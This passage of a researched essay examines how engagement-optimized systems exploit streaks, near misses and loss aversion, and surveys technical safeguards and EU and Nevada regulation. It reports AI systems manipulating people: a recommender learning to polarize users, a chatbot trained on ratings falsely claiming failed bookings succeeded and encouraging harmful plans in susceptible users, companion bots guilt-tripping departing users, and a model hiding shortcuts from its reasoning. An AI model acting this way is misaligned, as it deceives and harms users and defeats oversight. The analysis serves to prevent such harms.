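In seven experiments with more than 4,000 people, Silverman and Barasch tested this prediction that an intact streak keeps people going and a broken one discourages them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, the researchers' own summary, describes an experiment in which everyone did three strength exercises and logged them in an app. Everyone then did a fourth, but the researchers told some people that the app had not logged it. When they could choose what to do next, 66% of those with an intact streak chose another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Both groups had done the same four exercises and knew it, so the difference came from the app's record.

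Another experiment compared displaying an unbroken or broken streak with displaying no streak. People answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian. They were more likely to continue if the app pointed out an unbroken run of Portuguese questions, and less likely if it pointed out a broken one. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when they blamed something like a fault in the app, and less when they could repair it.

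Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal separate from getting fit or learning a language. This fits the idea that a streak acts as a reference point, although the experiments didn't measure loss aversion. Most of them used a simulated app and short runs of activity, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone loses a streak of several months. In the exercise experiment, people chose between two kinds of exercise, which is a much smaller decision than whether to delete an app.

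*The ABC of digital health* (2026), a review of health apps, describes streaks as highly effective while users feel able to keep them up, but likely to backfire once broken. It also cites research in which points, competition and similar rewards raised use in the short run but weakened people's own interest in the activity. If a system is scored on this month's sessions, its score would reflect the increased use but might not reflect the loss of interest.

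Almost half of participants in the streak research were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to save or repair a streak. That gives a company a reason to let streaks come close to breaking, and perhaps to break them. But as with near misses in puzzle games, this is profitable only if the extra income exceeds the revenue lost when people leave. If a user is worth $4 and a broken streak makes them two percentage points more likely to leave, each break costs the company 8 cents on average, while showing an ad typically earns a cent or two. INSEAD Knowledge advises businesses to help people keep their streaks by counting weeks instead of days, offer repairs, and avoid drawing attention to a broken streak.

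Warning people that they are about to lose a streak is much cheaper than making them lose it.

### How Duolingo learned which reminder to send

Duolingo sends its learners a daily reminder to practise. It used to pick each message at random from a pool its staff had written. In 2020, the company described the replacement system, a bandit algorithm that chooses a message for each learner each day and counts it as a success if the learner completes a lesson. The engineers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

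An ordinary bandit algorithm trained on Duolingo's records would have misestimated how well each message works, because Duolingo doesn't send every message to every kind of learner. Some messages make sense only for people who have placed a "streak wager", a bet within the app that they will keep their streak going. These people often practise whatever the message says. Suppose 80% of them would do a lesson anyway, and a streak reminder raises this to 81%, while a general reminder raises the rate among newcomers from 20% to 23%. The streak reminder has a much higher completion rate, but the general one persuades three times as many people per hundred. Duolingo's engineers therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. Without that correction, a system could easily overestimate the effect of threatening people's streaks.

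The engineers also found that a message was most persuasive when it was new to the learner. To keep the bandit from overusing its best message, they added a penalty for any message the learner had seen recently. The penalty fades over time, following the same forgetting curve that the app uses to decide when someone needs to revise a word.

The machine-learning engineer Boykis (2022), citing Duolingo's technical paper in *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, reports that the number of people using the app each day rose by 0.5% and the share of new users who came back rose by more than 2%. The comparison group also got reminders, chosen at random from a pool that years of A/B tests had already improved. The gain therefore measures the benefit of choosing among good reminders, not of sending them. For an app with ten million daily users, 0.5% would mean 50,000 more people a day.

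These results don't show that reminders about losing something worked better than other reminders. Duolingo's account singles out one message, "Time for [language]", which mentions neither a streak nor a loss. It did very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. The account doesn't compare messages that warn of a loss with messages that don't, so the bandit may have favoured warnings for some people, or hardly at all.

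The bandit chose the wording of a reminder while the rule for keeping a streak stayed the same, so it also had no way to find a near-miss target. It could learn when to remind people of a reference point they already had. This gave it less influence than setting the target would, but it is similar to Uber's message telling drivers that they were $10 short of a round figure.

Boykis, who was using Duolingo to learn Italian, felt guilty when the reminders arrived but defended them. Boykis argues that language learners need to practise often, so they and the company want the same thing, and suspects that this shared aim may explain more of the reminders' success than the machine learning does. The argument is persuasive for a person who would otherwise forget to practise, but weaker for someone who does the easiest lesson at 11:55 p.m. to save a streak, since the bandit is rewarded for that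 lesson too. Scoring reminders by what people can say in Italian after three months would distinguish these cases.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

A feed's operator faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it can see how long people stay but not whether they are glad they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies an operator that wants to make its users happy and assumes that happier users stay longer. The paper compares this operator to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

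In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and wants to see a limited number of items. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. A wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. The impulsive self wants only the next item. With probability p, an item appeals to it, and the user moves on to another item without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness".

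On average, a session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The first part is what the considered self wanted and the second is the overrun. The person's net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

because each item in the overrun costs time and gives the considered self nothing in return. If the benefit would be negative, the person doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 90%. The person then wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the operator makes the content more moreish without making it better.

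| Chance that an item pulls the person on (p) | Average items per session | Net benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

An operator watching only the middle column would see steady improvement, then a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the person with no benefit. In this example, that setting is a p of about 91%, which gives sessions of 20 items. The model therefore explains why some of the heaviest users of a social network announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

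Session length doesn't show which kind of change the operator has made. If the operator had raised q from 90% to 95% and kept p at zero, sessions would also have lasted 20 items, but the person's benefit would have been 20 instead of zero. Real changes often do some of both. Suppose more moreish content is also slightly more enjoyable, so that v rises from 2 towards 2.4 as p rises from zero towards 100%. The person then benefits most when p is 50%, where sessions last 11 items and the benefit is 11. An operator maximizing session length would push p to about 93%, where sessions last nearly 24 items and the benefit is again zero.

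The bandit in the worked example reached the same result when it set targets just below the level at which people quit. Neither result requires an operator with bad intentions. But the feed model includes no target or loss aversion, so it doesn't show that near misses are what make people want to keep scrolling. It also assumes that people foresee how long they will stay and avoid the app when a visit isn't worth it. People who underestimate how long they will stay would keep coming back even when it wasn't worth it, and the operator could push p higher.

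### Recommenders that change what people click on

In that model, people's tastes stay fixed while the operator looks for content that suits its purpose. A recommender that plans ahead can also increase its reward by changing those tastes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested in simulation whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to do this.

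The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scored a point for each click. There were five kinds of user. Strongly left-wing users, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Based on earlier research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side after seeing posts from the opposing side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender could see only which posts it had shown and which ones the user had clicked.

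The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their political leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. It then showed left-wing posts for the second half, when the users had become keener on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist posts to centrists, who weren't susceptible to the effect. The same strategy appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

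Rough arithmetic shows how provoking people can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user who sees 30 left-wing posts and never changes will click on 12 of them. The recommender might instead get only three clicks from the first 15 posts but raise the user's click rate to 75%. It would then get about 11 clicks from the last 15, for a total of 14.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler recommender that chose sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. This adds to their concern, because the learning algorithm arrived at the polarizing strategy whenever they retrained it, even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. But it also means that an operator could give up the polarizing strategy without losing many clicks.

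Their paper defines a recommender as exploiting users in this way if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. For targets, the equivalent question is whether a system would have set the same goals if missing them didn't affect how people feel. Researchers can answer this in a simulation by switching the effect off and retraining the system, but they can't switch it off in real people.

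The simulation shows that a system can find a weakness in people through ordinary training, when the weakness exists and the system can act on it. It doesn't show how strong the weakness is in real users, since the researchers chose its strength, and they describe their environment as highly simplified. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on an early version of this work but rewarded the recommender for pushing opinions in a chosen direction. That thesis is about deliberate misuse, and Sparr says it isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

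### Fitting a loss-aversion curve to each customer

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender no theory of human psychology. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), researchers at Adobe and two universities, argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* that recommenders should model people's biases, including loss aversion, and adjust "the steepness of the curves" and their turning points for each person. In prospect theory, this means estimating each customer's λ and reference point. They suggest starting with theme parks, cruise ships and hotel loyalty schemes, because these businesses record much more than clicks.

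They wanted the technology to be "win-win for both the marketer and the consumer", and said that nothing like it yet existed in industry. They also wrote that it would exploit people's departures from perfect rationality and could help companies keep users. The proposal doesn't explain what would stop a system from helping the marketer at the consumer's expense. If the system is scored on purchases or return visits, an accurate estimate of someone's λ is equally useful for sparing them losses and for threatening them with some.

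An earlier example in the same paper shows how a longer horizon can make it worthwhile to hold back an offer. A car company's website could offer a visitor a discount immediately, or it could start with an attractive finance deal, follow with a servicing offer, and save the discount for last. Suppose the first approach gets one click from every two visitors, who each come once, while the second gets one click from every visitor over four visits. The second has half the click rate per visit but twice as many clicks per person, so a system scored on clicks per person would learn to delay the discount. Delaying a discount is ordinary salesmanship, but the same score could also teach a system to keep a reward slightly out of reach as long as people keep returning.

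### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can write anything, so it has far more possible actions than a recommender with three sources. It also gets a direct score when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on such ratings to see what it would learn.

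The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then adjusted it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They had not written any manipulative tactics into the model, so it could find them only through chance variation in its replies.

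In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot would say that the booking had succeeded, or try to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a setting similar to therapy, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

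Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from what they had said about themselves and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A simplified scoring rule illustrates the incentive. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user likes it and −1 if they dislike it. Good advice for everyone averages 0.96, because the susceptible users dislike it, and harmful encouragement for everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users averages 1. That is just 0.04 better than good advice for everyone, and nearly all the conversations in a random sample will look fine.

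The obvious remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

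Of the evidence on feeds, reminders and chatbots, this study comes closest to showing that a learning system found a manipulative strategy on its own. The researchers knew what the model could do and what it was rewarded for, and they compared its behaviour before and after training. However, they built in the users' weakness by having another model describe the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. Real people give fainter clues, although a company with months of someone's conversations has many more of them. None of the settings involved a target or a near miss, but the result is relevant to targets because people respond to them so differently. If only a few users respond to near misses by working or spending more, a system could learn to produce near misses only for them, and the average user's record would show nothing unusual.

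### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. Unlike users of a feed, their users often announce that they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

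They then tested how six popular companion apps reply to goodbyes. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and said goodbye. Of 1,200 goodbyes, 37% drew a reply that used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others tempted the user to stay by mentioning something they might want to see, such as a selfie the chatbot claimed to have taken that day.

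In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people normally do little after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. People who received these replies were also more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app and criticize it to others, especially if the reply was needy or coercive.

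The curiosity tactic is somewhat like a near miss, because it puts a small reward within reach just as the person is about to stop. The chatbot can also invent the reward, and supply another as soon as the person has seen the first. The tactic would raise the score of a system rewarded for minutes of use today, but a system rewarded for whether people are still subscribers in six months might learn to avoid it, if people leave as readily as they said they would.

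The audit shows what the apps' chatbots wrote, but not why. A company could have instructed its chatbot to discourage users from leaving. On apps where users create the characters, some may have written clingy ones. A language model may also write this way because people in novels and online conversations do. Training for engagement may also have made such replies more common. This is plausible for at least one of the six apps, Chai, whose researchers described in 2023 how they had trained chatbots to hold longer conversations. Testing this explanation would require comparing the same model's replies to goodbyes before and after such training.

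### Addictive design in court

In 2026, courts and regulators considered the broader complaint that social media companies make their products addictive. In March, a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube, which a June ruling upheld. In July, the European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta, which can still respond before any final decision. In August, a court ruled on SB 976, a California law about children's use of "addictive feeds". None of these decisions is known to have depended on a threshold that an algorithm had learned.

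Lawsuits over addictive social media mostly target features that people designed, such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and frequent notifications. SB 976, as California passed it in 2024, defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user. That covers most personalized feeds, whatever score they maximize and whether or not they have learned to exploit anyone. The law also required platforms to hide like counts from children by default, which would remove one common reference point.

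Critics object that this approach is too broad. NetChoice, a technology trade group that sued to block SB 976, argues that choosing which posts to show people is speech protected by the US Constitution. Others doubt that a feature's effect can be separated from the content's, since nobody would scroll endlessly through posts that bored them. This second objection is serious for a feed, where the posts themselves are the attraction. It would be weaker against a system that held back likes or moved a target to keep people just short of it, because an investigator could vary the shortfall without changing the content.

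## How to rule it out by design

A ban on all targets would remove near-miss targets, but also CalFit's step goals, which helped people keep walking. Designers and lawmakers who want to keep useful targets need a way to tell them from near-miss targets, preferably before a product launches. They can ask three questions, none of which settles every case by itself: whether people would accept the target if they knew how it worked, whether they would endorse it afterwards, and whether it would still motivate them once they understood it.

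### Telling useful targets from harmful ones

A step goal based on someone's recent walking does well on all three. CalFit could have told its users that it was choosing the goals most likely to get them walking, and few would have objected, since they had joined to become more active. People who understand the formula still dislike falling short of the goal. It is less certain that they would endorse the goal three months later, but researchers can ask them. An app that raised the goal after every near miss to sell more training sessions would fail as soon as it disclosed this.

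Whether a driver bonus would still work if drivers understood it depends on software they never see. An offer of $100 for 96 rides is clear, and a driver who understands it has a good reason to pursue it. But if the dispatcher sends fewer rides to drivers who need only one more, drivers who knew this would value the bonus much less, and it would lose its effect. Disclosing only the number of rides and the prize would hide the problem.

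Acceptance also means less when a driver badly needs the money. A fairer test is whether drivers would choose the bonus over a slightly higher fare per ride that costs the company the same. A company that surveys only the drivers who earned the bonus will not hear from those who waited 45 minutes without earning it.

The slot machine is a harder case because people can understand a harmful influence and still be swayed by it. A player may know that the casino keeps a share of every bet and that a near miss predicts nothing, and still bet more after one. The player's opinion the next morning is more revealing. The café card with two free stamps, by contrast, probably relies on a misunderstanding, but it only brought ten coffees forward by about three days.

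Later endorsement therefore deserves the most weight, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. Disclosure is the better check before launch, as long as it covers both the target and what the software does with people's progress.

### Keeping distance out of the policy

The simplest technical safeguard is to fix the target and the rate of progress before people start, and then to stop the policy from using their distance to the target. In symbols,

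π(a | s, d) = π(a | s),

where π gives the probability of each action a, d is the distance to the target, and s is everything else the policy can see. A dispatcher that meets this condition treats a driver who needs one more ride the same as an otherwise identical driver who needs 40. It can't hold people back just before they succeed, because it doesn't respond to how close they are.

Both parts of the safeguard are necessary. The bandit that learned to set a target of 3.1 used only the average effort each target produced, so hiding people's current distance would not have stopped it. Someone also has to set a reasonable target instead of leaving the choice to the bandit. SamenGezond's written rule, which caps the goal, does this without any learning.

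The equation is also easier to satisfy than it looks. If s includes the number of rides a driver has completed and the terms of the bonus, then s already determines d. Every policy then satisfies the equation, including one that sends no rides to drivers who have completed 95 of the 96 rides they need for the bonus.

Deleting the ride count helps, but a system can still infer it from other data, such as hours online. Drivers in the Asian city that Chen, Luo and Yuan studied averaged 1.9 orders an hour, and at that rate a driver who has been online for 50 hours has completed about 95 rides. A dispatcher with no data on bonuses could still learn that drivers will put up with long waits after about 50 hours online. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out from a causal diagram which facts a system has an incentive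 to observe. One of its examples is a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity. Even if the designer removes ethnicity from the data, a name or an address may reveal it.

A stricter version limits the policy to a short list of permitted inputs, w, such as the driver's location, the time and the type of car. Two drivers with the same w then get the same treatment, however close they are to a bonus. Some information about bonuses can still leak in through w. If bonuses expire on Sunday night, a policy that makes everyone wait longer on Sunday nights will mostly affect drivers who are close to one.

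The safeguard also rules out some helpful uses of distance to a target. An app could no longer choose to tell someone that a ten-minute walk would complete the day's goal, and a dispatcher could not give a driver like Domingo a last ride home. A company can avoid much of the problem by paying in proportion to progress. Domingo would then have earned $98.96 for his 95 rides, and nobody would have gained much by delaying the 96th. But the company would lose the extra effort that a threshold produces.

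### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the system see everything but change what it gets credit for. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by trying to influence it. Users' preferences are one of their examples, and a person's reference point or belief that success is close would also fit.

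During training, the system's score for an action is what it would earn if the action had all its usual effects except those on the delicate state. The formula is

U(π, Z_ā, a),

where U is the total score, a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action, Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have developed under the default, and π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. Because a has no influence on Z_ā, the system can't raise its score by changing the delicate state.

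In their simplest example, a software agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path earns 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. A long path earns 1 point. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified learner evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore calculates no gain from pushing and takes the long path.

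But if the person falls into the river by accident, the modified learner takes the short path. By analogy, a puzzle game trained this way would have no incentive to cause near misses in order to change how players feel, but it could still learn to sell extra moves to players who had a near miss by chance.

The formula leaves a more serious problem in the target-setting bandit. The system still favours targets that people seem to miss, because a miss saves the operator the prize even when the target shown has no effect on the reference point. Suppose the default target is 2, so that training treats the person's reference point as 2 whatever number the app shows. The person then appears to do 2 units of work in every case. A target of 2 scores 1.8, because the person appears to meet it and the operator pays a prize worth 0.2. Any higher target scores 2, because the person appears to miss it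 and the operator pays nothing.

Training also no longer discourages targets that make people quit. People quit because of how a target makes them feel, and training ignores that effect, so a target of 4, which makes real people quit, now scores the same as a target of 2.5, which they meet. The operator can remove the system's preference for misses by leaving the cost of prizes out of the score, or by giving unclaimed prizes to other users so that a miss saves no money. But every target then scores the same, so a person has to choose one.

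The method is less useful for step goals, which get people walking by becoming their reference point, because a system that gets no credit for this effect can't learn which goals help. It is better suited to a dispatcher, because a dispatcher's main job is to move passengers, and it can do that well without influencing drivers' hopes.

Designers also need to know what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't establish this for effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, assuming a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or treating that state as fixed at its current value.

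Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Each version slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, which they acknowledge is hard to prove.

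### Penalizing the change itself

A penalty can cover unintended effects too, because it applies to a change in the person whether or not the system had an incentive to cause it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a recommender to maximize

r(u_now) + ν₁ r(u_start) + ν₂ r(u_random).

Here r measures how well the items a user picks match a set of preferences. The formula applies it to the user's current preferences, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. A recommender that gets a user to like items they would once have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

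The researchers tested this on simulated users with all three terms weighted equally. These are the average totals over each user's session:

| Recommender | Match with current preferences | With initial preferences | With preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| No penalty, looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Penalty, plans ahead | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

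Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead shifted users' preferences so far that their choices had no value by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The researchers also designed the simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable, which rewarded the recommender for shifting users toward them.

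A real company can't observe preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them with a model trained on past choices. In the simulation, the estimates ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly but overstated how well the unpenalized one matched users' initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

A penalty for changing people's preferences depends on the baseline used to measure the change. If the baseline is someone's starting preferences, the penalty applies even when a music app introduces them to jazz. Another option is to use random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender, but these also influence people. If an app adopts the penalty after manipulating someone for a year, their starting preferences already reflect the damage.

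The bandit example shows how much this matters. Suppose the system now loses 1.5 points for each unit by which a target moves the person's reference point away from a baseline:

| Target | Result | No penalty | Baseline of 2 | Baseline of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Met | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | Met | 2.3 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 3 | Met | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 3.1 | Just missed | 3 | 1.35 | 2.85 |
| 3.2 | Just missed | 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

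If the person used to aim for 2, the penalty works and the system leaves the target there. If an earlier version of the app had got them used to 3, the same penalty doesn't stop the system from choosing the near-miss target. The size of the penalty also matters. With a baseline of 2, the system chooses 3.1 if the penalty is below about 1.09 per unit and 2 if it is above that. No size of penalty makes it choose 3, the hardest target the person can meet.

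Penalties can also hide behaviour instead of preventing it. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, a system that loses points when people finish within 5% of a target might learn to stop them 6% short of it.

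### Rewarding later endorsement

An operator could ask people about their targets instead of guessing which changes are harmful. It might give the system a reward of 1 if a user says a month later that they would choose the same targets again, and 0 if they wouldn't. This makes the most informative of the three questions about targets part of the training.

People who have left the app are easy to overlook. Suppose 100 people get near-miss targets, 40 leave, and 45 of the remaining 60 endorse the targets. Another 100 get honest targets, 10 leave, and 60 of the remaining 90 endorse them. Among people who stayed, the near-miss targets have the higher endorsement rate, 75% to 67%. Counting everyone who left as a "no" reverses the result, to 45% against 60%. A system rewarded only for the answers it receives could learn to drive away the people who would have complained.

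A system can also influence the survey answers. It could send a congratulatory message or an easy win just before the survey, or keep expectations so low that any success seems generous. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. Delaying the survey by a month gives people time to discover such a lie, but the system can also use that time to influence their opinion.

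One response is to have the system judged by people other than those it is influencing. Farquhar and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Uesato and others to reward a system for an action other than the one it took. An operator of goal-setting software could show users a stranger's full history of goals and results, including how the software chose the goals, and ask whether they would want the same treatment. The software then earns no extra reward by winning over the person whose goals it sets. But the judges don't know how it felt to miss those goals, and an app that nearly everyone uses could gradually change what all of them consider normal.

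Endorsement is also a slow signal. A user who gets 30 daily targets gives one answer at the end of the month, and the system has to work out which targets led to it. If 65% of people endorse one version and 60% endorse another, an operator needs about 1,470 answers for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may be more practical to train on something else and use endorsement to decide whether to release the result. This optimizes less strongly for endorsement, though a company that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the highest endorsement is still optimizing for it.

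### The slot-machine rule

Credit rules, penalties and endorsement all require some knowledge of what people are thinking. Gambling regulators take the simpler approach of restricting what the machine can do.

Nevada's regulators ruled against engineered near misses at the end of the 1980s. Machines made by a company called Universal first determined at random whether the player had won. After a loss, a second step often chose a display in which the winning symbols almost lined up.

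Nevada's minimum standards for gaming devices, set out in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), allow only chance, the player's skill or a mixture of the two to determine the outcome of a game. The machine must display that outcome accurately and without misleading the player. All possible outcomes must be available on every play, and the machine must not change how it works based on how much of the players' money it has actually kept.

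Similar rules would work well for targets. A given amount of effort should bring the same progress at any distance from the target, which would rule out Pinduoduo's shrinking coins. Success should always remain possible, and a progress bar should be accurate. A company also shouldn't make a bonus harder to reach because it has already paid out too many. An inspector could check all of this without measuring anyone's loss aversion.

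But the section doesn't mention near misses or rule them out. Only machines that represent live gambling games, such as cards or dice, must give each symbol its real-world odds or disclose the difference. On an ordinary reel machine, a manufacturer could make the positions next to the jackpot especially likely to come up. Chance would still determine every result, but players would see many more near misses than on a physical reel with evenly weighted stops. Regulators might object that such a display is misleading. Machines must also meet separate technical standards, which the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) would thoroughly revise.

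The rules also let a machine choose which games to offer a player based on that person's skill or how much they spend. A learning system could therefore comply with the rules for each game and still steer heavy players towards the games with the most near misses.

Nevada's approval process would be harder to copy than its rules. The regulator's laboratory writes an explanation of how each new machine works, and the manufacturer must correct it or certify under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The manufacturer also needs approval before changing the software that determines wins and losses. A policy like the one in the Fitbit trial, which the researchers retrained every week, would need a new approval every week, and its makers might be unable to explain what had changed. A regulator would do better to approve fixed limits for such a policy, such as a constant rate of progress, and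 let it learn within them.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if this leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that do such harm.

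The article covers systems with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape the ban merely by showing that nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines on the article recognize that a system may pick up manipulative techniques in training. One of their examples of exploiting children is a game that uses AI to give each child personalized, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. A near miss that takes ten minutes a week from each of a million people may not qualify, even though together they lose almost 170,000 hours a week.

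The European Commission's newer proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), is better suited to small harms spread over many people. Published on 11 November, it would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online, would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions.

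The proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit companies from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Existing EU law has a similar rule only for online platforms, while this one would cover any business with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Because the rule depends on an interface's likely effect, it could apply equally to near-miss targets whether a designer wrote them or a system learned them.

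*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that another provision would treat the decision to continue using a service as a "transactional decision". Regulators could then challenge a practice that distorts when people stop playing or scrolling, even if it never gets them to spend money. The Commission's impact assessment also counts lost time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year.

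*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would also let people turn off addictive features and would ban loot boxes, which are paid prizes with random contents, for minors. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the law still leaves too much of the work to users. This is a serious weakness for near-miss targets, because people can't turn off something they haven't noticed, and those who respond most strongly may be the least willing to turn it off. Having these features off by default avoids part of the problem. EU recommendations for protecting children, summarized in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, include keeping streaks and push notifications off unless the child turns them on.

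Two European trade bodies said the proposal would mean "game over" for the games industry, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They attacked its restrictions on loot boxes, virtual currencies and "retention mechanics", the features that bring players back. Their objection is fair if the final law treats every streak or daily goal alike, since some of these features help people do what they want to do. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

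While they negotiate, lawmakers can draw on *Addictive online design* (2026), a review that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published on the same day as the proposal. It covers the psychology behind addictive features and the evidence on which policy measures work, including gaps and points of debate.

The Digital Fairness Act, even if it passes unchanged, won't cover bonuses for drivers and couriers, because it deals only with how businesses treat consumers. Those workers will have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's 2024 directive on platform work. The directive prohibits automated systems that put undue pressure on workers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

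### What AI developers tell their models

Some AI companies publish guidelines for their models' behavior that directly address engagement. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue revenue or upselling for the company as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is similar to the disclosure test for targets.

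These guidelines help only if later training doesn't undo them, as happened when Williams and colleagues rewarded a safety-trained chatbot for users' ratings. They also apply only to the model, not to the rest of the product. A fitness company could use a chatbot that follows them to write encouraging messages, while a separate bandit algorithm, rewarded for paid sessions, sets how far away the user's goal is.

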